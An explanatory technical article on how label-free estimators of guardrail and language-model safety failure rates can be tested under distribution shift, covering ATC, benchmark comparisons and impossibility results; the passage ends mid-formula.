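# Testing Label-Free Safety Estimators When No Labeled Data on Shifted Safety Behavior Exist

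## What is a label-free safety estimator, and how would one be tested?

A label-free safety estimator predicts how often a deployed language model, or a filter around it, fails on new traffic that nobody has checked for failures. It uses stored records of prompts, the model's responses and the filter's decisions. These records have no safety labels, which are judgments by a person or another trusted process of whether a response or decision was right or wrong under a stated policy. An ordinary safety evaluation needs labels for the cases it reports on, whereas a label-free estimator uses labels from elsewhere, usually from tests before release, and an assumption about how those tests carry over to the new traffic.

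For a language model, the estimator may predict the unsafe rate (the share of responses that violate the policy) or the share of harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses. For a guardrail, a separate model that classifies prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, it predicts the error rate, which counts both the harmful texts that the guardrail lets through and the harmless ones it flags. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026), a Microsoft study, formalizes the guardrail case. For a text x with correct label y (1 for "flag", 0 for "let pass") and guardrail decision ŷ, the task is to approximate P(y = ŷ | x, ŷ), the probability that the decision is correct, when y is unknown. Averaging this probability over a month of traffic gives an estimate of the guardrail's accuracy for that month.

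### Why the labels are missing

Expert judgment is expensive. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 model responses involving serious mental health situations. Those responses were a tiny sample of ChatGPT's traffic, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, call fresh labels prohibitively expensive and slow to collect, especially where the traffic keeps changing.

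Labels can also arrive late or never. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kuberski and colleagues, 2024), a paper on monitoring, starts from this problem. The problem is greater for safety, because someone who acted on bad medical advice from a chatbot has little reason to report back to its operator.

Privacy rules can forbid labeling. Faulkner and colleagues point to AI platforms that offer customers zero data retention, zero operator access or restricted human review. Under such terms, software can process a prompt, but employees are not allowed to read it. In the strictest settings, a second model is not allowed to read it either.

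The relevant conversations are also rare. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a team would have to read about a million randomly drawn messages to find a hundred, and only some of those will have received a poor response. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) adds that a model can look safe because its harmful outputs are rare, yet still produce them at the scale of a real deployment. Developers therefore write deliberately hard tests. On one such set, with more than 1,000 mental health conversations, OpenAI's automated graders scored an updated GPT-5 at 92% compliant with the desired behavior. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary traffic, so the remaining 8% does not predict how often the model fails there.

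Many teams use a judge, a model or classifier that assigns safety labels in place of a person. Counting a judge's "unsafe" verdicts on new traffic gives a label-free estimate, which needs the same testing as any other. Judges make mistakes, and *Estimating Tail Risks* lists these among the sources of error in its own method. Drift detection raises an alarm when inputs start to look different, but it does not estimate performance. Białek and colleagues note that such alarms often go off when performance has barely changed, and that they don't show how much it has changed or in which direction.

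### Source data, target data and shift

The source data are the labeled data that developers used to assess a system and tune an estimator. The target data are the new data, which are normally unlabeled. Each record is a pair (x, y), where x is the text to be judged and y is its correct safety label. The source records follow a distribution p_s(x, y), and the target records follow a distribution p_t(x, y), of which only the x part is visible. A shift is any difference between the two distributions. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, classifies shifts by what changes and what stays fixed.

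**Covariate shift** is a change in the mix of inputs, p(x), while the correct label for any given input, p(y | x), stays the same. The textbook's example is a classifier that learned cats and dogs from photographs and then has to sort cartoons. In safety, a clear case is language, since a request for help with a theft calls for the same decision in English as in Swahili. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark of guardrails in African languages, found that every family of models scored highest in English. The best reached an F1 score, a combined measure of missed and false flags, of 98.56 out of 100, but the English results did not carry over to low-resource languages, which have little training text. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) evaluated 61 model configurations in 10 languages and found that 22 of them were more vulnerable in English than in the low-resource languages.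 So even an operator who knows exactly which inputs have changed cannot assume whether safety will improve or worsen.

**Label shift** is a change in how common each label is, p(y), while the distribution of inputs within each label, p(x | y), stays the same. For example, when a disease spreads, more patients have it but the symptoms don't change. In safety, the equivalent is a change in prevalence, the share of inputs that are harmful requests. In tests by Faulkner and colleagues, Granite Guardian, the weakest of three guardrails, flagged on average 10% of harmless inputs and missed 59% of harmful ones. If those rates held everywhere, it would err on 34.5% of cases in a test set that is half harmful, but on about 12.5% of traffic where one input in twenty is harmful. It would still miss 59% of harmful inputs, and the share of its flags that are correct would drop from about 80% to about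 18%.

**Concept shift** is a change in p(y | x), which means the same input now has a different correct label. The textbook's example is soft drinks, whose names vary across the United States. In safety, a much more frequent cause is that companies rewrite the policies that determine the correct label. For *CaseLaw*, a study from the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) labeled 50,000 posts on hostility between men and women under an old and a revised policy, and the labels of 10,000 posts changed. According to *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026), experts at Pinterest relabel a fixed set of items after each policy update to measure its effect. The same problem exists for images, where *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) reports that existing guardrails often recognize risky content but fail to follow the current rules. *Binary Quantification and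 Dataset Shift* (2023), on estimating how common a class is in unlabeled data, ranks concept shift as the hardest type and reports no known method in its field that could counter it.

Real traffic can shift in several ways at once. A new product can bring in new languages, more abuse and a new policy in the same week. People also react to the system. The textbook mentions spammers who write new kinds of messages once a filter has learned the old ones.

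### Average thresholded confidence

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced, is simple enough to work by hand, and researchers still use it as a point of comparison. It needs a score s(x) for how confident the classifier is in its answer on each input, such as the highest probability that it assigns to any answer. The method then takes two steps. On the source data, choose the threshold t so that the share of cases with a score below t equals the known error rate:

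$$\Pr_{x \sim \text{source}}[s(x) < t] = \text{error rate on the source}$$

On the target data, keep t fixed, and take the share of cases below it as the estimated error rate:

$$\text{estimated error rate on the target} = \Pr_{x \sim \text{target}}[s(x) < t]$$

Suppose a guardrail is right on 900 of 1,000 labeled source cases. Its error rate is 10%, so we set the threshold t where exactly 100 of those cases fall below it. If 180 of 1,000 unlabeled target cases fall below t, the estimated error rate is 18% and the estimated accuracy is 82%. If labels obtained later show that the guardrail was right on 740 of those target cases, the accuracy estimate was 8 percentage points too high.

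The threshold only makes two counts match and does not separate right decisions from wrong ones. The table shows one way the counts could stop matching. Its split into four groups is invented to fit the totals above.

| | Source cases | Target cases |
|---|---|---|
| Below threshold, wrong | 60 | 130 |
| Below threshold, right | 40 | 50 |
| Above threshold, wrong | 40 | 130 |
| Above threshold, right | 860 | 690 |
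| Accuracy by ATC | 90% | 82% |
| True accuracy | 90% | 74% |

The threshold was set so that the 40 confident mistakes on the source cancel the 40 hesitant correct decisions. On the target there are 130 confident mistakes and 50 hesitant correct decisions, and the difference of 80 cases in 1,000 is the 8-point error. In general, ATC's error equals the share of confident mistakes minus the share of hesitant correct decisions, so ATC works on a new dataset to the extent that the two still balance there. Garg and colleagues found that it came two to four times closer to the truth than earlier methods on a range of benchmarks, and they proved that no such method can work for every kind of shift.

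This balance does not hold under concept shift. A guardrail that agreed with all 50,000 of Xiaohongshu's old labels would be wrong on 10,000 posts after the policy change, so its accuracy would fall to 80%. ATC would still return 100%, because the posts and confidence scores have not changed.

ATC also needs confidence scores, but commercial guardrails often return only a decision. Faulkner and colleagues work around this by training or prompting a separate model to predict whether each decision is correct. They caution that systematic errors in that model's probabilities would bias any average over all traffic.

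### Which way the error points

The estimation error is the estimated performance minus the true performance on one target dataset, here 82 − 74 = +8 points. For an unsafe rate, performance means the share of responses that are safe, so an estimated unsafe rate of 1% and a true rate of 3% give an error of 99 − 97 = +2 points. A positive error always means that the system looks safer than it is.

For safety, a positive error, meaning an overestimate, is the more dangerous kind. An operator who believes 82% when the truth is 74% leaves the guardrail in place, skips the extra human review and learns of the problem from the people it harms. An underestimate can lead to needless review or to a stricter filter that refuses more harmless requests, but the operator can discover the error by investigating the false alarm, whereas a reassuring estimate gives no reason to investigate.

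Most studies nevertheless report the mean absolute error (MAE), which averages the size of the errors over many datasets and drops their signs. An estimator that is 8 points too optimistic on every dataset has the same MAE as one that is always 8 points too pessimistic. Losing the sign is a concern because Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, compared three earlier estimators across many image benchmarks and found that they usually overestimated accuracy, by more as the true accuracy fell.

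Rosenfeld and Garg proposed computing an upper limit on the error rate instead of a best guess, so that inaccurate estimates would tend to be too high rather than too low. Their limit held in nearly all of their tests. Computing it requires training a second classifier to disagree with the first as much as possible on the target data. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) points out that if the second classifier disagrees less than it could, the limit comes out lower and looks more precise, but the true error can exceed it.

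The MAE is also misleading when failures are rare. If the true unsafe rate is below 0.5% on every test dataset, a method that always returns "no failures" has an MAE below 0.5 percentage points. That would be an excellent score for an accuracy estimator, but the method is worthless. A test of a safety estimator therefore has to report signed errors and compare them with the true failure rate.

### Testing a model and testing its estimator

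When a team tests a model, each labeled response is one observation, so a thousand of them can measure a figure such as the unsafe rate fairly precisely. When a team tests an estimator, each observation is a whole dataset. A thousand labels from one target dataset yield only one estimation error, like the +8 above, and the team cannot tell from it whether the estimator is usually 8 points too high or was too high this once by chance. Rosenfeld and Garg plot their results this way, with one point for each shifted distribution.

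To test an estimator properly, researchers tune it on source data only, then run it on a target dataset with the labels hidden and record the estimate. They then uncover the labels, compute the true performance, and take the difference between the two as the error. They repeat this on many target datasets that differ from the source in different ways, and look at the whole spread of errors. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) follows this pattern for image classifiers and uses the true target labels only to compute the estimation error.

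This procedure requires labels on shifted data, but the estimator is needed because those labels are missing. For ordinary accuracy, researchers have addressed this problem with public collections such as WILDS, which provide labeled data from real-world shifts. We have found no comparable collection for refusal and harmlessness.

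## How are label-free accuracy estimators tested where shifted labels exist?

When the shifted data have labels, researchers can run the test described above, hiding the labels until the estimator has produced its estimate. A test of a safety estimator would have to follow the same protocol.

### The protocol

Garg and colleagues ran the protocol in a form that later papers largely kept. They trained each classifier with four random seeds, so that the result would not depend on one lucky run, and then froze it. They set ATC's threshold on held-out labeled source data. They reported the MAE and plotted estimated against true accuracy, with one point per target dataset. A perfect estimator puts every point on the diagonal.

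The protocol works only if the target labels stay hidden until the estimates are final. A researcher who tries twenty versions of an estimator and publishes the one with the lowest estimation error on the target data has used the target labels for tuning, even if no version took them as input. Garg and colleagues state that they tuned no hyperparameters and took the training settings from earlier benchmarks.

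The "true" accuracy used to score an estimator is itself measured on a finite sample. If a classifier is right 74% of the time, its accuracy on 1,000 labeled cases will typically be about a point above or below 74%. Even a perfect estimator would therefore have an MAE of about one point on target datasets of that size.

### Where the shifted labels come from

Researchers have four ways to get labeled shifted data without paying for a new labeling project each time. The examples and counts below come from tests by Garg and colleagues.

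| Kind of shift | Example | Source of the labels | Target datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | ImageNet-C, photographs with added noise, blur or pixelation | The original photographs | 95 (19 corruptions at 5 strengths) |
| Re-collection | ImageNetv2, new test photographs for the same categories | Fresh labeling | 3 |
| New subpopulations | BREEDS, where the test set contains only subtypes missing from training | An existing hierarchy of categories | 99 for each of 4 tasks |
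| Real-world change | WILDS, with data from other places, times and people | Records that came with the data | 2 to 18 for each of 4 tasks |

In BREEDS, the classifier has to recognize a broad category from subtypes it wasn't trained on. It might learn "dog" from some breeds and then be tested only on others. The 99 target datasets for each task combine these new subtypes with the corruptions and re-collections in the first two rows.

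WILDS, which Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021, is the closest of these to ordinary deployment. Garg and colleagues used four of its tasks. FMoW contains satellite images, with training images from 2002 to 2012 and target images from later years in five world regions. RxRx1 contains microscope images of cells, and its shift comes from small differences between laboratory runs. In Amazon, a model predicts star ratings from product reviews, and the target reviews come from people who wrote none of the training reviews. In CivilComments, a model classifies online comments as toxic or not, and the target datasets are defined by whether a comment mentions one of eight groups, such as women, Muslims or Black people.

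The large counts in the table are a little misleading. All 95 corrupted versions of ImageNet come from the same photographs and are run through the same classifier, so they are far from 95 independent tests. They also make up 95 of the 99 target datasets for ImageNet, so an average over all 99 would mostly measure how well an estimator handles blur and noise. Garg and colleagues therefore report corruptions and natural shifts separately.

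### What the 2022 tests found

Garg and colleagues compared ATC with four other methods:

- Average confidence takes the classifier's mean confidence on the target data as its accuracy. This is right if the classifier is calibrated there, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time.
- Difference of confidence starts from the accuracy on the source data and subtracts however much the mean confidence has fallen.
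- Importance reweighting recomputes the source accuracy after giving more weight to the source cases that resemble the target data. Here the resemblance was in the classifier's confidence, sorted into ten bins.
- Disagreement trains a second classifier on the same data with a different random seed, and takes the share of target cases on which the two disagree as the error rate.

The table gives MAE in percentage points. All methods ran after temperature scaling, a standard correction that adjusts a classifier's confidence to match its accuracy on source data.

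| Target data | Average confidence | Difference of confidence | Importance reweighting | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (WILDS) | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| FMoW (WILDS) | 12.8 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| RxRx1 (WILDS) | 4.8 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| CivilComments (WILDS) | 11.0 | 11.0 | 10.8 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
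| ImageNet, corruptions | 8.5 | 7.9 | 10.1 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| BREEDS Entity-13, new subtypes | 21.6 | 21.2 | 22.0 | 20.6 | 6.6 |
| BREEDS Nonliving-26, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.3 | 31.5 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC had the lowest error in every row, but its error ranged from 0.8 to 18.3 points across rows under the same procedure.

The CivilComments row matters most for safety because deciding whether a comment is toxic is close to what a guardrail does. ATC had its largest WILDS error on this task, at 7.1 points. (The paper's text gives a range of 0.4 to 5.8 for ATC's errors on CIFAR, ImageNet, MNIST and WILDS, which the 7.1 in its own table contradicts.) If a guardrail is wrong on 10% of cases, an error of 7 points in either direction would put its estimated error rate at 3% or 17%, and an operator would probably treat guardrails with those two rates very differently.

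Disagreement did badly on both text tasks, at 17.9 and 16.7 points. This is probably because, as Li and colleagues describe, two models can agree more often under a shift even when both are consistently wrong. Two guardrails trained on the same examples could easily make the same mistakes.

Every method did much worse on new subtypes. ATC's errors on the four BREEDS tasks were 6.6, 10.6, 11.4 and 18.3 points, compared with 4.2 to 10.3 points on the subtypes seen in training. The other methods' errors were between 20 and 32 points. Many safety shifts can be modeled as new subtypes. For example, a guardrail that learned "fraud" from phishing emails may later have to classify fake investment schemes, which have the same correct label but look different.

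Garg and colleagues also built a small artificial example that shows one way ATC overestimates accuracy. Each case has one feature that determines its class and another that usually matches the first. The classifier relies partly on the second feature. If the target data differ only in how often the two features match, ATC estimates the accuracy correctly. If the target cases are instead closer to the border between the classes, the classifier makes more mistakes with confidence above the threshold, and ATC's estimate is too high. For a guardrail, this second change would correspond to harmful requests worded more like harmless ones.

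### Error in points or correlation

Many papers report as their main result how well an estimator's score tracks true accuracy across datasets, rather than the MAE. R² measures how closely the datasets fall on a straight line when score is plotted against accuracy, with 1 for a perfect line and 0 for no linear relationship. Rank correlation measures how well the score orders the datasets by accuracy.

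R² and rank correlation can both be perfect while the estimates are far off. Suppose a guardrail's true accuracy on four datasets is 90, 80, 70 and 60%, and an estimator returns 95, 90, 85 and 80%. The estimates are in the right order and lie exactly on a line when plotted against true accuracy, so both measures equal 1. But every estimate is too high, the mean absolute error (MAE) is 12.5 points, and the error grows from 5 to 20 points as true accuracy falls.

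*MANO* (Xie, Odonnat et al., 2024) proposed a score of this kind and tested it against 11 others on 12 image benchmarks. MaNo normalizes the classifier's outputs for each image to add up to one, raises them to the fourth power, averages them over all images and classes, and takes the fourth root. The result lies between 0 and 1 but isn't an accuracy. A classifier that is completely certain of every answer scores 0.56 with ten classes and 0.32 with a hundred, whether or not the answers are right.

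Turning such a score into an accuracy estimate requires fitting a line through datasets whose accuracy is known, which takes labeled shifted data. Xie and colleagues did this in an appendix, fitting the line on 90% of the datasets and testing it on the remaining 10%. On Office-Home, a benchmark of household objects in different visual styles, MaNo correlated better with accuracy than plain average confidence did (average R² of 0.85 against 0.77), but its estimates were less accurate (MAE of 3.1 points against 1.8). A tenth of so small a benchmark is perhaps one or two datasets, so the reversal could be chance.

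The line may also fail to transfer from one kind of shift to another. Garg and colleagues tested this on BREEDS with difference of confidence. They fitted a line on labeled datasets with familiar subtypes and applied it to datasets with new ones. On Living-17, the fit reduced the MAE from 24.3 to 13.7 points, but ATC reached 10.1 without target labels. ATC also had a lower error on two of the other three tasks. For safety, the labeled datasets needed to fit such a line are missing.

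Correlation is still useful because, as Xie and colleagues point out, a ranking is enough for deciding which datasets to label or retrain on first. An operator who can afford to label conversations from only one of ten countries could use a well-correlated score to choose the country. The score would not show whether the guardrail is acceptable there.

The correlations that Xie and colleagues report also vary widely with the kind of shift. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the estimator MDE reached an average R² of 0.96 and ATC reached 0.93. On PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, MDE dropped to 0.05 and ATC to 0.49, while MaNo reached 0.89. Tests on corrupted images alone would not have revealed MDE's poor performance on PACS.

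A correlation computed over only a few datasets can look better than it is. On RxRx1, most of the methods that Xie and colleagues tested reached a perfect rank correlation of 1. Garg and colleagues drew only three target datasets from RxRx1. If Xie and colleagues also used three, a random ordering would get a perfect result one time in three, because they ignore the sign of the correlation and so count a completely reversed order as perfect.

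### The same estimator in another laboratory

In 2026, Li and colleagues repeated much of the 2022 comparison, again only on images, and added newer methods. Their own method, FRAP, uses a second, broadly trained model called CLIP, which matches images with text descriptions. FRAP rescales CLIP's confidence to match the classifier's, blends the two sets of predictions with more weight on whichever model is more confident, and measures how well the classifier's predictions agree with the blend. It then applies an ATC-style threshold.

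In a 2026 comparison, FRAP had the lowest mean absolute error averaged over 18 groups of target datasets, at 6.5 points. COTT was next at 6.7, and ATC had about 8.5. FRAP was the best method on 6 of the 18 groups.

The more surprising result comes from comparing the two papers on benchmarks that appear in both. The table gives the MAE in points.

| Target data | Average confidence, 2022 | Average confidence, 2026 | ATC, 2022 | ATC, 2026 |
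|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 14.8 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 13.8 |
| CIFAR-10, natural shifts | 6.9 | 11.5 | 2.9 | 12.7 |
| FMoW, satellite images | 12.8 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| BREEDS Nonliving-26, new subtypes | 29.9 | 19.5 | 18.3 | 8.9 |

On MNIST, ATC was clearly better than average confidence in the 2022 tests but about seven times worse in the 2026 tests. Garg and colleagues trained a simple fully connected network, while Li and colleagues trained a convolutional one, which is better suited to images. Li and colleagues also included classifiers saved at different stages of training and averaged over more than one architecture. Any of these differences could explain the reversal.

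An estimator's published error applies to a particular classifier and a particular shift. An operator who replaces a guardrail with a new version can't assume that the estimator's error stays the same, even if the traffic doesn't change.

Li and colleagues also treated the second model's answers as correct labels and counted how often the classifier agreed, which is close to how many safety teams use a judge. The MAE was 10.3 points with CLIP as the second model and 9.2 with SigLIP, a similar model. Both are worse than ATC, which needs no second model. When they kept the rest of FRAP but replaced the second model's answers with random ones, the MAE was 8.1 points, still better than treating the second model's answers as correct. These tests used image classifiers, and a strong language model may judge harmful text much better than CLIP judges digits and satellite images. But the result is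 a reason to test a judge-based estimate before relying on it.

### Baselines an estimator has to beat

The simplest estimate is that accuracy on the target data equals accuracy on the source data, which requires no target data. In the earlier example of a guardrail whose accuracy fell from 90% to 74%, this "unchanged" estimate is 16 points too high and ATC's estimate is 8 points too high, so ATC predicted half of the drop. Without this comparison, a reader can't tell whether an error of 8 points is good. If accuracy had fallen by only 3 points, an estimator with an error of 8 points would be worse than assuming no change.

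Neither Garg and colleagues nor Li and colleagues compare against this baseline. Some of the small errors in their tables may therefore come from shifts that hardly affected the classifier. On Amazon reviews, for example, three quite different methods all had errors between 2.3 and 2.4 points.

Other simple baselines are the classifier's average confidence and, for any method that fits a line on labeled datasets, the average accuracy on those datasets. For a safety estimator, another baseline is to always predict "no failures".

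### Language models

AEBench does include the "unchanged" estimate, and it tests a language model. Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evaluation of Capability Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, ran 12 estimation methods on Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, with ten datasets. Seven are classification tasks, including multiple-choice questions and judging the sentiment of film reviews. The other three ask the model to find answers in a text and are scored by recall, the share of the words in the correct answer that the model's answer contains. None of the datasets is about refusal or harmful content. The closest are two that ask the model to spot invented claims in dialogues and summaries.

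Five of the methods estimate performance directly, for example from average confidence or with ATC. The other seven use many labeled sets to learn how some feature of the data relates to the model's performance, then apply that relationship to unlabeled data. The features include confidence, word frequencies and several measures of the model's uncertainty.

In the main experiment, the test data came from the same distribution as the labeled data. The table shows the average MAE over the ten datasets, in points.

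| Method | MAE |
|---|---|
| Average confidence | 28.7 |
| Average confidence after temperature scaling | 19.2 |
| ATC | 4.4 |
| Average performance on the labeled data ("unchanged") | 3.5 |
| Best method with one feature | 3.4 |
| Best method with several features | 3.4 |

The "unchanged" estimate beat ATC, and the best of the other methods beat the "unchanged" estimate by less than 0.2 points. This is partly a result of the test design, since performance doesn't change without a shift. Hu and colleagues conclude that their uncertainty-based methods perform best, which is true in the table, but the margin is too small to justify adopting them.

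On the text-answering tasks, average confidence did poorly because it was too low, which contradicts Hu and colleagues' interpretation that language models are overconfident. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, the model's recall was 94% and the average confidence was off by 68 points. Since confidence cannot exceed 100%, the estimate must have been far below the recall. The same arithmetic applies to the other two text-answering datasets. The MAE doesn't show the direction of the error, and a team that lowered its estimates to correct for overconfidence on these tasks would make them worse.

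Hu and colleagues then tuned the methods on one dataset and tested them on another. For each pair of datasets, they report the lowest error of any method. This scoring is generous, because an operator would have to choose a method before seeing the labels. The table compares that lowest error with the difference between the model's scores on the two datasets, which is roughly the error of the "unchanged" estimate.

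| Tuned on | Tested on | Difference in the model's scores | Lowest error of any method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosmosQA (commonsense reading) | Invented claims in summaries | 25.0 | 24.9 |
| SQuAD | TriviaQA, Wikipedia texts | 28.8 | 26.2 |
| SQuAD | TriviaQA, web texts | 23.8 | 20.0 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | Invented claims in summaries | 13.5 | 12.8 |
| CosmosQA | Invented claims in dialogues | 20.4 | 9.6 |
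| CosmosQA | MMLU (exam questions) | 24.4 | 3.7 |
| IMDB film reviews | Amazon product reviews | 3.6 | 3.6 |

In the first four rows, the best method did little better than assuming that nothing had changed. The model scored 86% on CosmosQA and 61% on the summaries, and no estimator predicted more than a tiny part of that 25-point drop.

The encouraging row is CosmosQA and MMLU, where the model's accuracy also fell by about 24 points and ATC predicted most of the drop. The same model and source data gave one of the best results and one of the worst, depending on the target.

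Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to similarity between the datasets. Film reviews and product reviews are both sentiment tasks, so an estimator tuned on one works on the other. But the model's scores on the two differ by only 3.6 points, which is also the lowest error of any method, so a simpler explanation for this pair is that there was almost no drop to detect. A benchmark could separate the two explanations by including pairs of similar datasets on which the model's performance differs a lot. The "unchanged" estimate would fail on such pairs, so any estimator that succeeded would have to be using information from the unlabeled data.

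## What can success on known shifts show about a shift nobody has labeled?

An estimator that does well on one labeled shift can do badly on another. ATC did well on re-collected ImageNet photographs but badly on new subtypes. Better engineering might narrow that gap, but Garg and colleagues proved in the paper that introduced ATC that no engineering can close it for every shift.

### Why no estimator works for every shift

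Suppose a researcher knows everything that it's possible to know without target labels. That means the whole source distribution p_s(x, y) and the whole distribution of target inputs p_t(x). The missing piece is p_t(y | x), the probability of each correct label for a given target input. Let 𝒫 be the set of all versions of p_t(y | x) that are compatible with this knowledge and with whatever the researcher assumes about the shift. Garg and colleagues' Proposition 1 then reads:

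$$\text{the target accuracy of any classifier is identifiable} \iff \mathcal{P} \text{ has exactly one member}$$

"Identifiable" means that the available information leaves only one possible value. If 𝒫 has one member, the researcher knows the labels' distribution and can compute the accuracy. For the other direction, suppose 𝒫 has two members, p and p′, which disagree about some texts. A guardrail could pass every text that is more likely to be harmful under p than under p′, and flag every text that is less likely to be. Each of these decisions is more likely to be wrong under p, so the guardrail has a higher error rate under p than under p′, even though the source data and the target inputs are the same.

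This guardrail exists only for the proof. With a real guardrail, the disagreements between p and p′ might cancel out and leave the same error rate, but nobody can tell from unlabeled data whether they do.

An estimator returns one answer for a given set of inputs, so if two different accuracies fit those inputs, the answer is wrong for at least one of them. Therefore, without assumptions about the classifier, no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift (Corollary 1).

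Garg and colleagues give an example in which label shift and covariate shift explain the same unlabeled data equally well but usually imply different error rates. The two classes follow overlapping bell curves, and the target inputs contain the same curves in a different mixture. The mixture could have changed through label shift, where one class has become more common, or through covariate shift, where some inputs have become more common.

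An invented example shows the same thing with counts. A guardrail is run on 1,000 source inputs, half of them harmful, and flags 60% of the harmful ones and 20% of the harmless ones, or 400 in total. On 1,000 target inputs, it flags 280. To keep the arithmetic short, the only two kinds of input in this example are "flagged" and "passed".

| | Source | Target under label shift | Target under covariate shift |
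|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, harmful | 300 | 120 | 210 |
| Flagged, harmless | 100 | 160 | 70 |
| Passed, harmful | 200 | 80 | 240 |
| Passed, harmless | 400 | 640 | 480 |
| Total flagged | 400 | 280 | 280 |
| Error rate | 30% | 24% | 31% |

Under label shift, the guardrail still flags 60% of harmful and 20% of harmless inputs, so 280 flags imply 200 harmful inputs. Under covariate shift, three quarters of flagged inputs and one third of passed inputs are still harmful. The operator sees 280 flags in both cases, but the guardrail's accuracy has improved under label shift and fallen slightly under covariate shift.

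The two error rates differ for most classifiers in Garg and colleagues' example, which is enough for the corollary. Their claim that the rates differ for every classifier is too strong, because one term in their proof has the wrong sign. If the two classes are equally common in the source, a classifier with its boundary midway between the curves has the same error rate under both explanations.

### A safety example

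An operator has 10,000 unlabeled conversations from the past week. Of these, 9,000 are familiar, and we can assume that 1% are unsafe, as in the source data. The other 1,000 are about a topic that the source data never covered.

If 1% of the 1,000 new conversations are also unsafe, the total is 90 + 10 = 100 unsafe conversations out of 10,000, or 1.0%. If 30% of them are unsafe, the total is 90 + 300 = 390, or 3.9%. An estimator that has only the source data and the 10,000 unlabeled conversations receives the same inputs in both cases, so it must return the same number. The midpoint, 2.45%, minimizes the worst-case error but is still wrong by 1.45 points either way. Randomizing the answer doesn't help, since the average error would still be at least 1.45 points in one of the cases.

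In general, if a share w of the traffic is new, and its unsafe rate could be anywhere from a to b, then the best possible estimator still has a worst-case error of

$$\frac{w\,(b - a)}{2}$$

Here that is 0.1 × (30 − 1) / 2 = 1.45 points. The formula doesn't include the number of conversations, so ten million unlabeled conversations with the same mix would leave the same error. *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (2026) makes this point for a more general class of shifts, where even unlimited labeled source data and unlabeled target inputs may not distinguish two explanations.

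Labeling some of the new conversations helps much more than success on known shifts. If a reviewer reads ten randomly chosen new conversations, the chance that all ten are safe is about 90% when the unsafe rate is 1%, and about 3% when it is 30%.

An operator who worries most about overestimating safety could always report 3.9%, but that estimate would be 2.9 percentage points too pessimistic whenever the truth is 1.0%. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* for classifiers that return a list of plausible labels instead of a single label. They construct two target distributions with the same source data and the same unlabeled inputs. A method without target labels can make its lists long enough to be reliable under both, but the lists will then be longer than necessary under one of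 them.

A judge model might correctly label the new conversations in the example, since a person who read them would usually see which ones are unsafe. But its verdicts would depend on how it interprets the policy, and that interpretation comes from neither the source data nor the unlabeled traffic. Using the verdicts means assuming that the interpretation is correct on the new topic, which the source data can't confirm because they contain no such conversations.

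### What a benchmark adds

Every label-free estimator therefore depends on an assumption about how labels relate to inputs after the shift. ATC assumes that confident mistakes and hesitant correct decisions still occur in equal numbers. An operator can't check such an assumption on unlabeled traffic. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) shows how to compute a model's error on new data under covariate shift, but it lists covariate shift itself among the assumptions that observable data cannot directly test.

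A labeled benchmark can test the assumption only on the shifts it contains. If ATC's estimates come within a point of the true accuracy on twenty kinds of photographic noise, the assumption held for those twenty. This is good evidence about a twenty-first kind of noise, but little evidence about paintings or a new language, because nothing in the test connects them to noise. A benchmark therefore supports an estimator for a family of shifts, and applying that result to a new shift requires an argument that the shift belongs to the family.

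Han and colleagues set thresholds for each class on source data. These thresholds stayed reliable under some real shifts in images and videos but failed under others, which is why the argument is needed.

### Counting shifts instead of prompts

The strength of a benchmark's evidence depends mainly on how many independent shifts it includes. Suppose an estimator's error varies across shifts with a standard deviation of 6 points, and the limited number of labels in each dataset adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. With 13 datasets, one per shift, the standard error of the estimator's average error is about 1.69 points. Collecting a hundred times as many labels for each dataset reduces it to 1.66. Spreading the original labels over 52 datasets, each from a different shift, reduces it to 0.88.

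To generalize from tested shifts to a new one, researchers need an assumption that links them. The usual one is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the shifts is equally probable, as if the new shift came from the same pool as the old ones. *Model-free generalized fiducial inference* (2023) gives the formal definition and notes that the condition is slightly weaker than assuming independent draws from one distribution. Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, apply the idea to whole environments. One of their examples is a set of electrodes that measure brain chemicals. The electrodes may be exchangeable even though readings from two of them aren't, because individual electrodes differ.

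Now suppose that a researcher tests a safety estimator on 13 shifted datasets, as many as Faulkner and colleagues used for guardrails, and it never fails. (This is hypothetical, since none of their models beat the simple baseline on all 13.) The researcher defined "failure" before the test, for example as overestimating safety by more than 2 points. Let p be the chance of failure on a shift from this pool. If the shifts are independent draws, the chance of 13 successes in a row is

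$$(1 - p)^{13}$$

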